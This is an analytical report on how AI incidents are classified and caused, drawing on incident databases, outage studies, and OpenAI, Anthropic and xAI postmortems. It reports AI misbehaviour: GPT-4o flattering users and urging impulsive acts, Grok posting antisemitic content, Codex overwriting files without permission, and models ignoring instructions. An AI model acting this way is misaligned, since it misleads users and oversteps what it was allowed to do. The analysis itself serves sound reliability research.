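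These trends do not show that models have become more reliable. Suppose a database receives 100 reports of model failure every year, while reports of deepfake fraud rise from 100 to 300. The model's share falls from 50% to 25%, although the number of reported model failures has not changed. MIT's figures follow a somewhat similar pattern. The AI Incident Database publishes MIT labels for 988 incidents, with 283 attributed to malicious actors and 261 to system failures. In the tracker version, which has about 1,200 incidents, the counts are 426 and roughly 270. If the labelling stayed consistent, incidents attributed to malicious actors grew by about half, while those attributed to system failures barely increased.

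The total number of reports is just as hard to interpret. Booth (2026) writes in *TIME* that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Either more harm or closer press attention could explain that rise.

The choice of subject has a similar effect. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 privacy and ethics incidents and traces many of them to poor decisions by organisations. A sample of privacy incidents will include many decisions to collect or keep data. Likewise, a third of Jiao and colleagues' incidents (447) concern the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, where model accuracy is seldom the problem.

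### Moving one category

The model's share also depends on how researchers classify borderline cases. Two of the studies have a category with almost the same name but classify it differently. Li and colleagues put "failure to comply with contextual norms" under development, with 36 incidents, while Jiao and colleagues put "violation of contextual norms" under deployment, where it is their most common cause, with 398 incidents (30%).

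As a sensitivity check, we can apply each study's filing rule to the other. Moving the 398 incidents to the model's side would bring the model's share to (196 + 398) / 1,331, or 45%. Removing the 36 incidents from Li and colleagues' development group would leave between 82 and 90, because at most eight incidents in that group have a second development label.

| Where contextual norms belong | Model share, Li and colleagues | Model share, Jiao and colleagues |
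|---|---|---|
| With the model | 24% | 45% |
| With deployment | 16% to 18% | 15% |

The published shares are 24% and 15%, which suggests that models are less to blame in incidents involving children. Counting the category under deployment in both studies nearly eliminates that difference. Counting it under the model in both reverses the difference, with the child study's share almost twice the other's.

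The 45% is an outer limit, not a corrected estimate, because the two definitions differ. Li and colleagues mean a system that does not meet its user's expectations, for example by producing gibberish, whereas Jiao and colleagues mostly mean that someone has put a system into a setting where it breaches expectations about safety, age, supervision or consent. It may be that few of their 398 incidents fit the narrower definition.

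Some incidents could reasonably be attributed to either the model or the context in which it was used. My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this mainly as a breach of contextual norms, which makes sense if the same replies would have been acceptable for adults. But a developer could train a model to avoid such topics with children. Li and colleagues' coders might have called the case a failure of safety guardrails, which they file under development.

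Every 100 incidents reassigned to the model add 7.5 percentage points to its share. Reassigning all 398 would still leave the model below half, since a majority would require 470. Jiao and colleagues' finding that the main cause usually lies outside the model therefore holds up under this check, but their figure of 15% for the model's share depends heavily on the filing rule.

A broader definition of "the model" has a similar effect on Li and colleagues' results. Of the 112 incidents in their design group, 86 involve problematic collection or use of data, such as gathering people's material from the internet without their consent. A model trained on such data may work perfectly, so these incidents are not evidence of faulty behaviour. If we count all incidents to which the developer's work contributed, design and development together account for up to 46% of incidents.

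The share of incidents attributed to AI depends on how the question is worded, even when the incidents and the classifier stay the same. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, the AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause of 699 (71%) and humans as the main cause of 281 (28%), but only 26% fall under system failures. The main-cause label records whose action or decision led to the harm, and it covers an AI system that produces harmful content even if a user wanted that content. Since 416 incidents are labelled intentional, at least 127 of those attributed to AI must also carry that label (699 + 416 − 988), so the 71% figure is not a rate of malfunction.

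MIT's timing label can be misread in a similar way. It records the stage at which the reports place the risk, and an incident database collects harm from systems that are mostly already in use. Training and design may therefore have caused more than the 2% of incidents labelled "pre-deployment". The Arkansas care algorithm discussed below, for example, did its damage in use, although the error was in the software.

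### Misuse is not an interaction effect

An incident can have a cause outside the model without being an interaction effect. Jiao and colleagues describe harm to children as "overwhelmingly sociotechnical", meaning that it arises from people and institutions as well as from technology. Deployment, governance and misuse together account for 1,076 of their incidents (81%), but many of these are not interaction effects.

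In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The app did what its users wanted. Jiao and colleagues rightly label this malicious use, and testing the app alone would have revealed the danger.

Another example is the 227 incidents that Jiao and colleagues attribute mainly to a failure to comply with regulations or governance requirements. In a related case, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after parents asked it to delete them. Amazon could have ended that practice regardless of what its customers or other firms did.

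The clearest candidates for interaction effects are the 146 incidents (11%) that Jiao and colleagues attribute to over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design. In one, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such an exchange can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold, so testing replies one at a time would miss the danger. Even this label combines a user's reliance on the system with a company's design choice, which the company may be able to change on its own.

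The same problem affects Li and colleagues' figure for failures in use. Subtracting the 198 incidents of malicious use from the 301 leaves 103, or 21% of the sample. Only 23 of these were labelled "improper use", which covers the lawyers who filed invented precedents. The other 80 are a mixed group involving undisclosed or unwelcome use. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after a flood of poor AI-written stories. That is an interaction effect, because an editor can easily reject one bad story but not thousands. Other incidents in the group are disputes over AI images that replaced the work of human artists, where a single publisher's decision may be the whole cause.

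The boundary between malicious use and breached norms is also uncertain. Of the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation in the child study, Jiao and colleagues attribute 138 to contextual norms, 100 to malicious use and 78 to breaches of governance rules. If coders had treated all 138 as malicious use, its overall share in the study would have risen from 22% to 33%, and that of deployment and governance would have fallen from 59% to 48%. Different coding could therefore move incidents from the large category of contextual norms to malicious use, as well as to the model.

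Hoffmann's scheme suits the question better because it separates misuse, failures of oversight and integration harm, and lets these categories overlap. They overlap in the case of an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass. ETS, which ran the test, used voice recognition to catch people who took it for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS could declare a result invalid, but even with this check, they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

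Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much. The totals showed an absurd rate of suspicion, but apparently nobody looked at them. Both the software and the staff were at fault, so a researcher could classify this case as a technical failure or an oversight failure, depending on which they were counting. Hoffmann's 45% for AI failure can therefore include incidents that better oversight would have prevented.

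None of the studies measures interaction effects in the strict sense. That would require testing the parts separately and then together, which coders working from news reports cannot do.

### What reaches the news

Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents (86%) from a monitor run by the OECD. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. A harm that builds up without any single event is unlikely to produce such a group. Li and colleagues left this monitor out because it selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly, so the two studies also differ in how their incidents were selected.

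Chicago's gunfire detectors show the kind of harm that news coverage can miss. The city's police introduced ShotSpotter, which listens for gunshots, in 2016. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation which found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, doubling the previous number. As a result, officers reached emergency callers later and were less likely to arrest a suspect. Few reporters would trace one late patrol car to an AI system, and the harm became clear only when researchers compared response times over several years. Hoffmann expects integration harm of this kind to be underrepresented in the database, whereas misuse of generative AI has attracted much attention.

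Causes inside the developer's organisation are also hard for reporters to see. In a survey by Gao and colleagues, 97% of 86 practitioners rated the content of the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important. But the researchers could link only 66 of the 874 incidents (8%) to that data, a gap they attribute to the database's focus on what users experience. Someone who reports a biased answer usually cannot inspect the examples that taught the model to give it.

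Companies rarely supply the missing information. Li and colleagues note that firms have little incentive, and often no duty, to publish problems they find during design and testing. Employees who use AI without permission have their own reasons to keep quiet. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* also reports that developers and users disclose too little. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) discusses the related criticism that reliance on the media limits what people can learn from the AI Incident Database about implementation failures.

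Selection can strongly distort the shares. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents each of deepfake fraud, wrong chatbot answers and slow harms at work, and that news outlets cover 10% of the frauds, 2% of the wrong answers and 0.2% of the slow harms.

| | Actual incidents | Reported incidents | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | 1,000 | 100 | 82% |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 20 | 16% |
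| Slow harms at work | 1,000 | 2 | 2% |

Even if coders classified every report correctly, they could still find fraud 50 times as common as slow harm. A larger database drawn from the same news outlets would not correct this, because more reports reduce random error but not selection bias.

Dramatic malfunctions attract coverage, which raises the model's share of reported incidents, while flaws in training data stay hidden, which lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but the databases probably undercount interaction effects that develop slowly. Jiao and colleagues say this about emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, and they warn that their many cases of sexualisation don't prove these other harms are less common.

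### What coders cannot know

Coding rules also determine what happens to incidents whose cause is unclear. Jiao and colleagues included an incident only if the report had enough detail to identify a type of harm and a cause, so their percentages describe only incidents with an apparent cause. Suppose that 30 of 100 incidents seem to come from the model, 30 seem to come from something else, and 40 are unclear. A study that leaves out the unclear ones will report a model share of 50%, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

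Sometimes even the harm is uncertain. Li and colleagues discuss a chatbot that persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. They could not tell whether the decision was wrong, so they assumed the worst case and coded it as harm. This is a reasonable way to study risk, but it means that some of their 499 incidents are cases of only possible harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, has stricter rules. Coders must support each label with an exact quotation from the incident record or the linked articles, and they may not draw on general knowledge. If no passage supports a label, they must write "unknown". These rules stop coders from inventing a cause, but a label can still be wrong if a reporter blamed the wrong cause. An allegation in a lawsuit also counts as reported harm, whether or not a court later accepts it.

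How much an incident report reveals may depend on whether someone has forced a company or an agency to examine its system. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. Despite their complaints, according to Hoffmann, neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. It had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Before the lawsuit, someone carefully classifying the incident from news coverage could not have determined whether the cause was a budget cut, a strict assessment or the algorithm.

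## What do engineering records of AI outages show?

Engineers who run an AI product can inspect the kind of software that stayed hidden in Arkansas until the lawsuit. Their records include incident tickets, which staff open when a service fails, bug reports, which users post on a project's public page, and traces, which log what a system did step by step. Most of the recorded causes are in the software and hardware around the trained model, often where two components meet, and rarely in the model itself. Engineers can usually repair such faults. But the records cover a narrow range of failures, because a ticket exists only if somebody noticed that a service was not working.

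### Outages that start outside the model

This pattern predates chatbots. Papasian and Underwood, both engineers at Google, examined outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines in *How ML Breaks* (2020). Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with spreading the work across many machines. McGlohon's (2021) conference slides on running such systems list similarly ordinary causes, including badly checked releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

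People who run language models on their own computers report similar problems. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 705 failures that users of the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper attributes 320 of them (45.4%, although it prints 45.7%) to the environment and infrastructure, such as incompatible software libraries or too little memory. Another 181 came from users' settings and coding mistakes, 101 from software bugs, and 83 from damaged files or problems with number formats. The remaining 20 had no known cause.

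None of these groups is meant for flaws in the trained weights. Yu and colleagues attributed all 239 reports of garbled or otherwise wrong output to other causes. In 41 of them, the fault was in the code that converts text into the units a model processes, though someone who saw only the garbled text would probably have blamed the model. Their search also favoured technical faults because it used words such as "error", "crash" and "hang", which a user complaining about an invented biography might not use.

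Two studies from Microsoft cover large cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. It attributed 94 (60%) to the inference engine, which loads a trained model and runs it to answer requests. It attributed another 31 to infrastructure, 25 to model configuration and 6 to operations. Only about five of the 156 were cases of invalid output.

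The engine's 60% share depends on how the coders sorted similar problems. They put "resource exhaustion" under the engine but "compute capacity constraints" under infrastructure, though both can mean too few processors for the work. Moving the roughly 27 exhaustion incidents to infrastructure would lower the engine's share to 43% and raise infrastructure's from 20% to 37%. If an incident had several causes, the coders chose the one that came first in its written summary, so the order in which an engineer listed the causes could decide the category.

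Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed severe Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that the causes were more evenly spread. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of incidents, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customer usage 14.1% and operator errors 12.7%. Company policy prevented them from publishing the number of incidents. Their scheme has no category for the model either. They note that a faulty processor can make a sound model produce gibberish.

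### Failures between components

*Compound AI System Reliability*, the study of 150 incidents in products with several components, sorts failures by where they began.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, the search for relevant documents | 38 | A search index no longer matches the questions |
| Generation of the answer | 31 | A model invents facts after receiving irrelevant documents |
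| Tools | 29 | One slow outside service holds up other requests |
| Orchestration, the control of what runs when | 28 | A program repeats a failing step all weekend, at a cost of $2,400 |
| Integration, the passing of data between programs | 24 | Two programs encode text differently |

One of the retrieval failures shows how two working components can fail together. To search by meaning, software uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software embeds every document in advance and stores the results in an index. When a question arrives, the software embeds that too and returns a fixed number of documents, those with the highest cosine similarity:

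cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a document. The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The comparison makes sense only if the same model produced both embeddings. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. Model A uses the first for medicine and the second for money, and model B does the reverse. Model A turns a question about a dose into (0.9, 0.1). It turns a page on dosage into (0.8, 0.2) and a page on billing into (0.1, 0.9). Model B turns the same pages into (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1).

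| | Similarity to dosage page | Similarity to billing page | Page returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A embeds question and pages | 0.99 | 0.22 | Dosage |
| Model A embeds question, model B embeds pages | 0.35 | 1.00 | Billing |

*Compound AI System Reliability* describes a real incident in which a scheduled job rebuilt a company's index with a newer OpenAI embedding model, but the software kept embedding questions with the old one. Both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so the format did not reveal the mismatch. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of documents because it returns the nearest ones, however distant they are. The language model then wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material. This continued for nine days, until a user complained.

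Either embedding model would have worked if the company had used it for both jobs. The failure is therefore an interaction effect in the strict sense, and embedding the questions with the newer model would fix it.

Similar failures occur between a language model and its scaffolding. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 bug reports from four projects for running or building agents. It found 255 bugs (8.4%) that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way and the scaffolding handled the response badly. In one, Google's coding agent Gemini-CLI wrote a description of a code change and put some words between backticks, a kind of quotation mark. The description was valid, but the scaffolding passed it through a command line, which treats words between backticks as commands, and those words disappeared.

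The same model behaviour can have different results in different scaffolding. When models gave tools unexpected values, 11 of 12 cases in the LangChain framework ended in a crash. In Gemini-CLI, 13 of 29 led to endless retries, and in the CrewAI framework, 5 of 7 produced a raw error message. These differences fit how each project handles errors, but the models and tasks also varied, so this was not a controlled test.

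The 8.4% is the closest figure in these studies to a rate of interaction effects between models and software. It excludes interactions between ordinary programs and covers only reports with enough discussion or a proposed fix.

Agents can also fail in their dealings with one another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in more than 1,600 traces from seven systems in which several agents share a task. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor specification of the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The traces come from benchmark tasks, so they show how teams of agents fail but not how often those failures cause harm. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.88), but a language model labelled most of the traces. Those labels may be unreliable, because in *MAESTRO* (2026), a test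 suite for multi-agent systems, several language models judged the same answers against the same correct solutions and sometimes disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred.

### Failures without an alarm

In 51% of the compound-system incidents, the product passed all its health checks while its output was wrong, which *Compound AI System Reliability* calls silent degradation. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Ordinary monitors measure response times, error codes and whether a program is running, so a wrong answer that arrives on time with a success code can go undetected.

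At Microsoft, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from older kinds of service. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may narrow as they mature. Underwood (2021) had already told engineers in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents therefore first come to light in public.

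The share of silent failures varies greatly with the type of record.

| Record | Closest measure of silent failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Severe Microsoft incidents, 2020 to 2024 | Invalid output | 14.5% |
| Users' reports on open models | Garbled or otherwise wrong output | 34% |
| Bugs between models and scaffolding | Wrong result without a warning | 42% |
| Compound-system incidents | Wrong output while health checks pass | 51% |
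| *MAESTRO* test runs | Plausible but unusable answers | 75% |

The definitions differ, and users can immediately see that some output is garbled. Still, the share is lowest where only failures severe enough to disrupt customers count, and highest in tests where researchers examined the answers themselves. Real products have no answer key to check against, so their records probably undercount silent failures. The average of 4.2 days also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet.

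*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in one personal assistant, which Wu built and runs. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person found about 70% of them by reading the assistant's messages and noticing something odd, while thousands of automated tests kept passing.

In one case, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail. The software wrote the resulting error messages into the same channel as its data, and a language model then received them with an instruction to look for themes. The model produced an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, which the assistant sent to its user as a routine digest. Sending error messages to a separate channel was enough to stop this sequence of failures.

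A coder who saw only the digest would label the incident a hallucination. Wu calls it a system failure, because the model did what it was trained to do with the text it received. Both can be right. A model that flagged the error messages would also have prevented the false report, so a counterfactual test could identify two root causes, and Wu chose the one Wu could repair. The evidence is limited because Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent coders, and the collection includes only silent failures.

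### Why engineers can often patch these interactions

Most of these failures belong in the earlier grid's category for causes that lie between components but that a local change can remove. Programmers can specify exactly what one program must send to another and have the software enforce that requirement. For instance, the company with the mismatched index could store the embedding model's name with the index and reject questions embedded with any other model. In tests where researchers deliberately introduced faults, such checks caught most silent failures before users saw them.

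A timeout problem at Microsoft shows the same thing. The front end cut off long requests that the servers behind it went on to complete successfully. Engineers changed the system to send answers in pieces, which kept the connection active. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% within a month. Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers, but they treat the figures as a sign that the fix worked, not as proof.

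Software also differs from people in how it responds to a repair. The hospital pharmacist read less carefully because the model's drafts were usually right, but a search index does not become less accurate because the questions have improved. Repairing one software component is therefore less likely to create a new weakness in another. And when an operator forgets a step, engineers can often automate it. In Wu's system, a finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, which had to be done by hand. Wu's remedy was a program that compares the list of intended jobs with the actual schedule.

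Language models make this less reliable, as the records of the 255 bugs show, because much of what passes between a model and its scaffolding is ordinary language.

| What the model did | Bugs | Project accepted a fix to the scaffolding | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent unexpected values to a tool | 62 | 22 (35%) | 5 (8%) |
| Used the wrong message format | 49 | 18 (37%) | 5 (10%) |
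| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 (16%) | 22 (33%) |

Software can check whether a value is missing or a message has the right format, but checking whether a model has followed an instruction is much harder, and developers more often leave that to training. One user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that it had overwritten edits without permission, and suggested that the scaffolding check for newer versions of a file first. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

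Chen, Chen and colleagues found an accepted scaffolding fix for only 62 of the 255 bugs (24%). The rest may still be patchable, since in 116 cases the developers responded without settling where the repair belonged, and in 38 they did not respond.

An outage can also end without engineers repairing its cause. In the earlier Microsoft study, bugs in code caused 21.5% of incidents, but changes to code ended only 7.6%. On-call engineers often chose a rollback instead, and 19.7% of incidents ended without intervention. In the later study, engineers did nothing beyond monitoring in 75 of 156 cases. These figures describe only how the service recovered, so engineers may or may not have repaired the fault later.

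### What never becomes a ticket

The rules for including an incident also make faults look more repairable than they are. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) covers 409 bugs from five frameworks and includes only bugs with a confirmed fix. It also excludes failures such as hallucinations, in which the code works as intended but the agent does not achieve its goal. Every bug in the sample is therefore a software fault that somebody could patch. The study is more informative about where such faults occur. The layer that connects a framework to its models had the most bugs (25%), but only 47% of the fixes there came with a test to catch the same fault in future.

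Selection matters even more in the compound-system study. Each of its 150 incidents had to involve at least two interacting AI components and have a documented root cause. Coders assigned each incident to the boundary where it began, so the study could hardly have found that failures at boundaries were rare. The 53 private incidents came from a small number of organisations, and the 97 public ones are weighted towards two popular frameworks. The counts can show at which boundaries failures began in this sample, but not how often AI products fail at boundaries rather than inside a component.

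At least one root cause reported in *Compound AI System Reliability* is also wrong as described. According to the paper, a threshold of 0.85 passed from a Python program to a TypeScript one and came back larger by 10⁻¹⁷. A test for exact equality then supposedly failed, and the system lost 23% of its results. But both languages normally store such numbers in the same 64-bit format, in which neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, some eleven times the reported change. The original and returned values would therefore be stored as the same number, and the test would have passed.

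The results may well have disappeared for another reason. For example, if one program had rounded the threshold to 32 bits, the threshold would have changed in the eighth decimal place and the test would have failed. The error affects one incident out of 150 and does not overturn the totals, but it shows that a documented root cause can be wrong. Outsiders cannot check the private reports for similar mistakes.

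The largest omission is harm to people who are neither customers nor operators. Microsoft's severity ratings measure the effect on customers, and people who post bug reports are mostly trying to get software to work, so neither source is likely to record what happens to a third party. In the Baltimore school incident, the detector's operating records could have looked normal, with an image coming in, a label going out and an alarm arriving on time. Unless the school complained, an engineer would have had no reason to open a ticket about the student police handcuffed.

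## What do investigators with inside access find?

Complaints can prompt investigations that monitoring would not. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each investigated public complaints about their products' behaviour and published an explanation. They had records that outside coders lack and could run counterfactual tests. Each company identified specific changes that it could undo, but nearly all of these changes did damage only in combination with something else, such as another update, users' habits or a particular type of chip.

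### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described a combination of causes.

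OpenAI trains such a model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

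Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 6 points, and three new changes favour the flattering answer by 3, 2 and 2 points. The frank answer still wins by at least 3 points if OpenAI adds only one of the changes, but loses by 1 if it adds all three.

OpenAI did test the combined changes. It tries adjustments separately, then merges them and evaluates the merged model before launch. But none of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model did well on prepared questions and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it and the company looked at their ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the test users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

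The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this fault because, like the new reward signal, it partly measured whether users approved. A model that training has pushed towards pleasing people will tend to do well on such a test.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, and its reporting included details that OpenAI's own account had left out. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder reports from the same investigation that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. This suggests that OpenAI had a commercial reason for trusting the numbers it later admitted were the wrong ones.

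OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results look good.

The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it could not show which of them mattered. To separate the effects of just three changes, OpenAI would have to train and compare up to eight versions of the model (2³), and this update contained more than three changes.

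The rollback may not have removed the underlying problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. That was weeks before the April update, so the version OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same fault. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

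### Anthropic's serving bugs

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

| Bug | What went wrong | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers meant for a different length of text | 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour |
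| Output corruption | A wrong setting on some servers caused errors as the model generated text | Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days, Sonnet 4 for about nine |
| Token selection | A compiler bug interfered with the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

The third bug is the hardest to see from outside. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the serving software chooses from only the most likely ones, the "top k". Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these tokens on Google's TPU chips. The compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, had a hidden bug that affected this step, so a good model could assign sensible probabilities and still produce a poor word.

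Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Routing was also "sticky", as Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. One user could get repeated bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing, and averages across all requests would hide the difference. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

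Anthropic's first public diagnosis was incomplete. On 9 September, according to a status note that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the company named two bugs and marked both as resolved. Its postmortem of 17 September listed three. If the company had stopped investigating once it had a plausible cause and a patch, it would have missed one of the bugs.

An earlier exchange shows why such bugs are easy to overlook. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had deteriorated, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a comment Willison recorded, that the model file never changes, that every server runs the same software, and that Anthropic could see nowhere for drift to occur. The 2025 bugs showed that what users receive can change even when the model file does not.

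Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places and better tools for investigating users' reports. Mike Hearn, a software developer whose comment InfoQ quotes, objected that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results and that the company was relying on more evaluations instead of ordinary unit tests. His objection has some merit for this bug, because engineers can automatically compare an approximate list of the top tokens with an exact one, without judging whether Claude's prose has become worse.

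### Three product changes at Anthropic

Complaints about Claude Code returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again reported three causes, this time in the product built on the model. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

The first cause was a deliberate change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Some users had faced delays so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in internal tests the model seemed only slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about it. The harm came from the lower default in combination with people's tendency to leave settings unchanged. Anthropic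 restored the higher default on 7 April.

The second cause was a caching bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each change to a program. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, engineers wanted to delete that reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of its reasons, so users found it forgetful and repetitive. Because of the deletions, requests also no longer matched the stored copies, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected.

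The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Interactions between parts can hide a defect as well as cause a failure.

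The third cause was a system prompt instruction, added on 16 April, that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a form of counterfactual test, removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

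That result was reason enough to remove a line that was easy to remove, but it is modest evidence of cause. If engineers run 20 independent evaluations and each has a 5% chance of showing a spurious drop, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both models were given the same test. InfoQ (2026) cites one user's report of better output after a workaround as further confirmation, but a single before-and-after comparison adds little evidence.

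Anthropic's fixes included having more staff use the exact public version, testing every prompt change on each model, and releasing risky changes gradually. It also checked whether an AI reviewer could have caught the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

In both Anthropic cases, users were right that answers had become worse, but the company traced the causes to the software around the model. In OpenAI's case, training had changed the model itself. Nobody could have distinguished these two kinds of cause using only the complaints.

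### xAI's old code

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised that Friday. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed an update containing "deprecated code", meaning old code due for retirement. The code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including those with extremist views.

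By this account, the code and the extremist posts together caused the failure. The code would have done less damage on a network without such posts, and the posts became a problem for Grok only once the code let them shape its replies. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI removed the code and restructured the system. The reported statement does not explain why no test caught the problem before release.

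The public first learned of a different change, which xAI had made to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that these instructions and Grok's training had probably both played a part. That article appeared before xAI's statement, so it does not rebut it, and both explanations may be right. Only xAI could test whether either change was enough alone, by running Grok with the old code, with the new instruction, with both and with neither.

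How long each failure lasted depended partly on how visible it was.

| Change | Time until removal or reversal |
|---|---|
| xAI's deprecated code | 16 hours |
| Anthropic's brevity instruction | 4 days |
| OpenAI's flattering update | About 5 days |
| Anthropic's caching bug | 15 days |
| Anthropic's routing bug | 30 days |
| Anthropic's lower effort default | 34 days |

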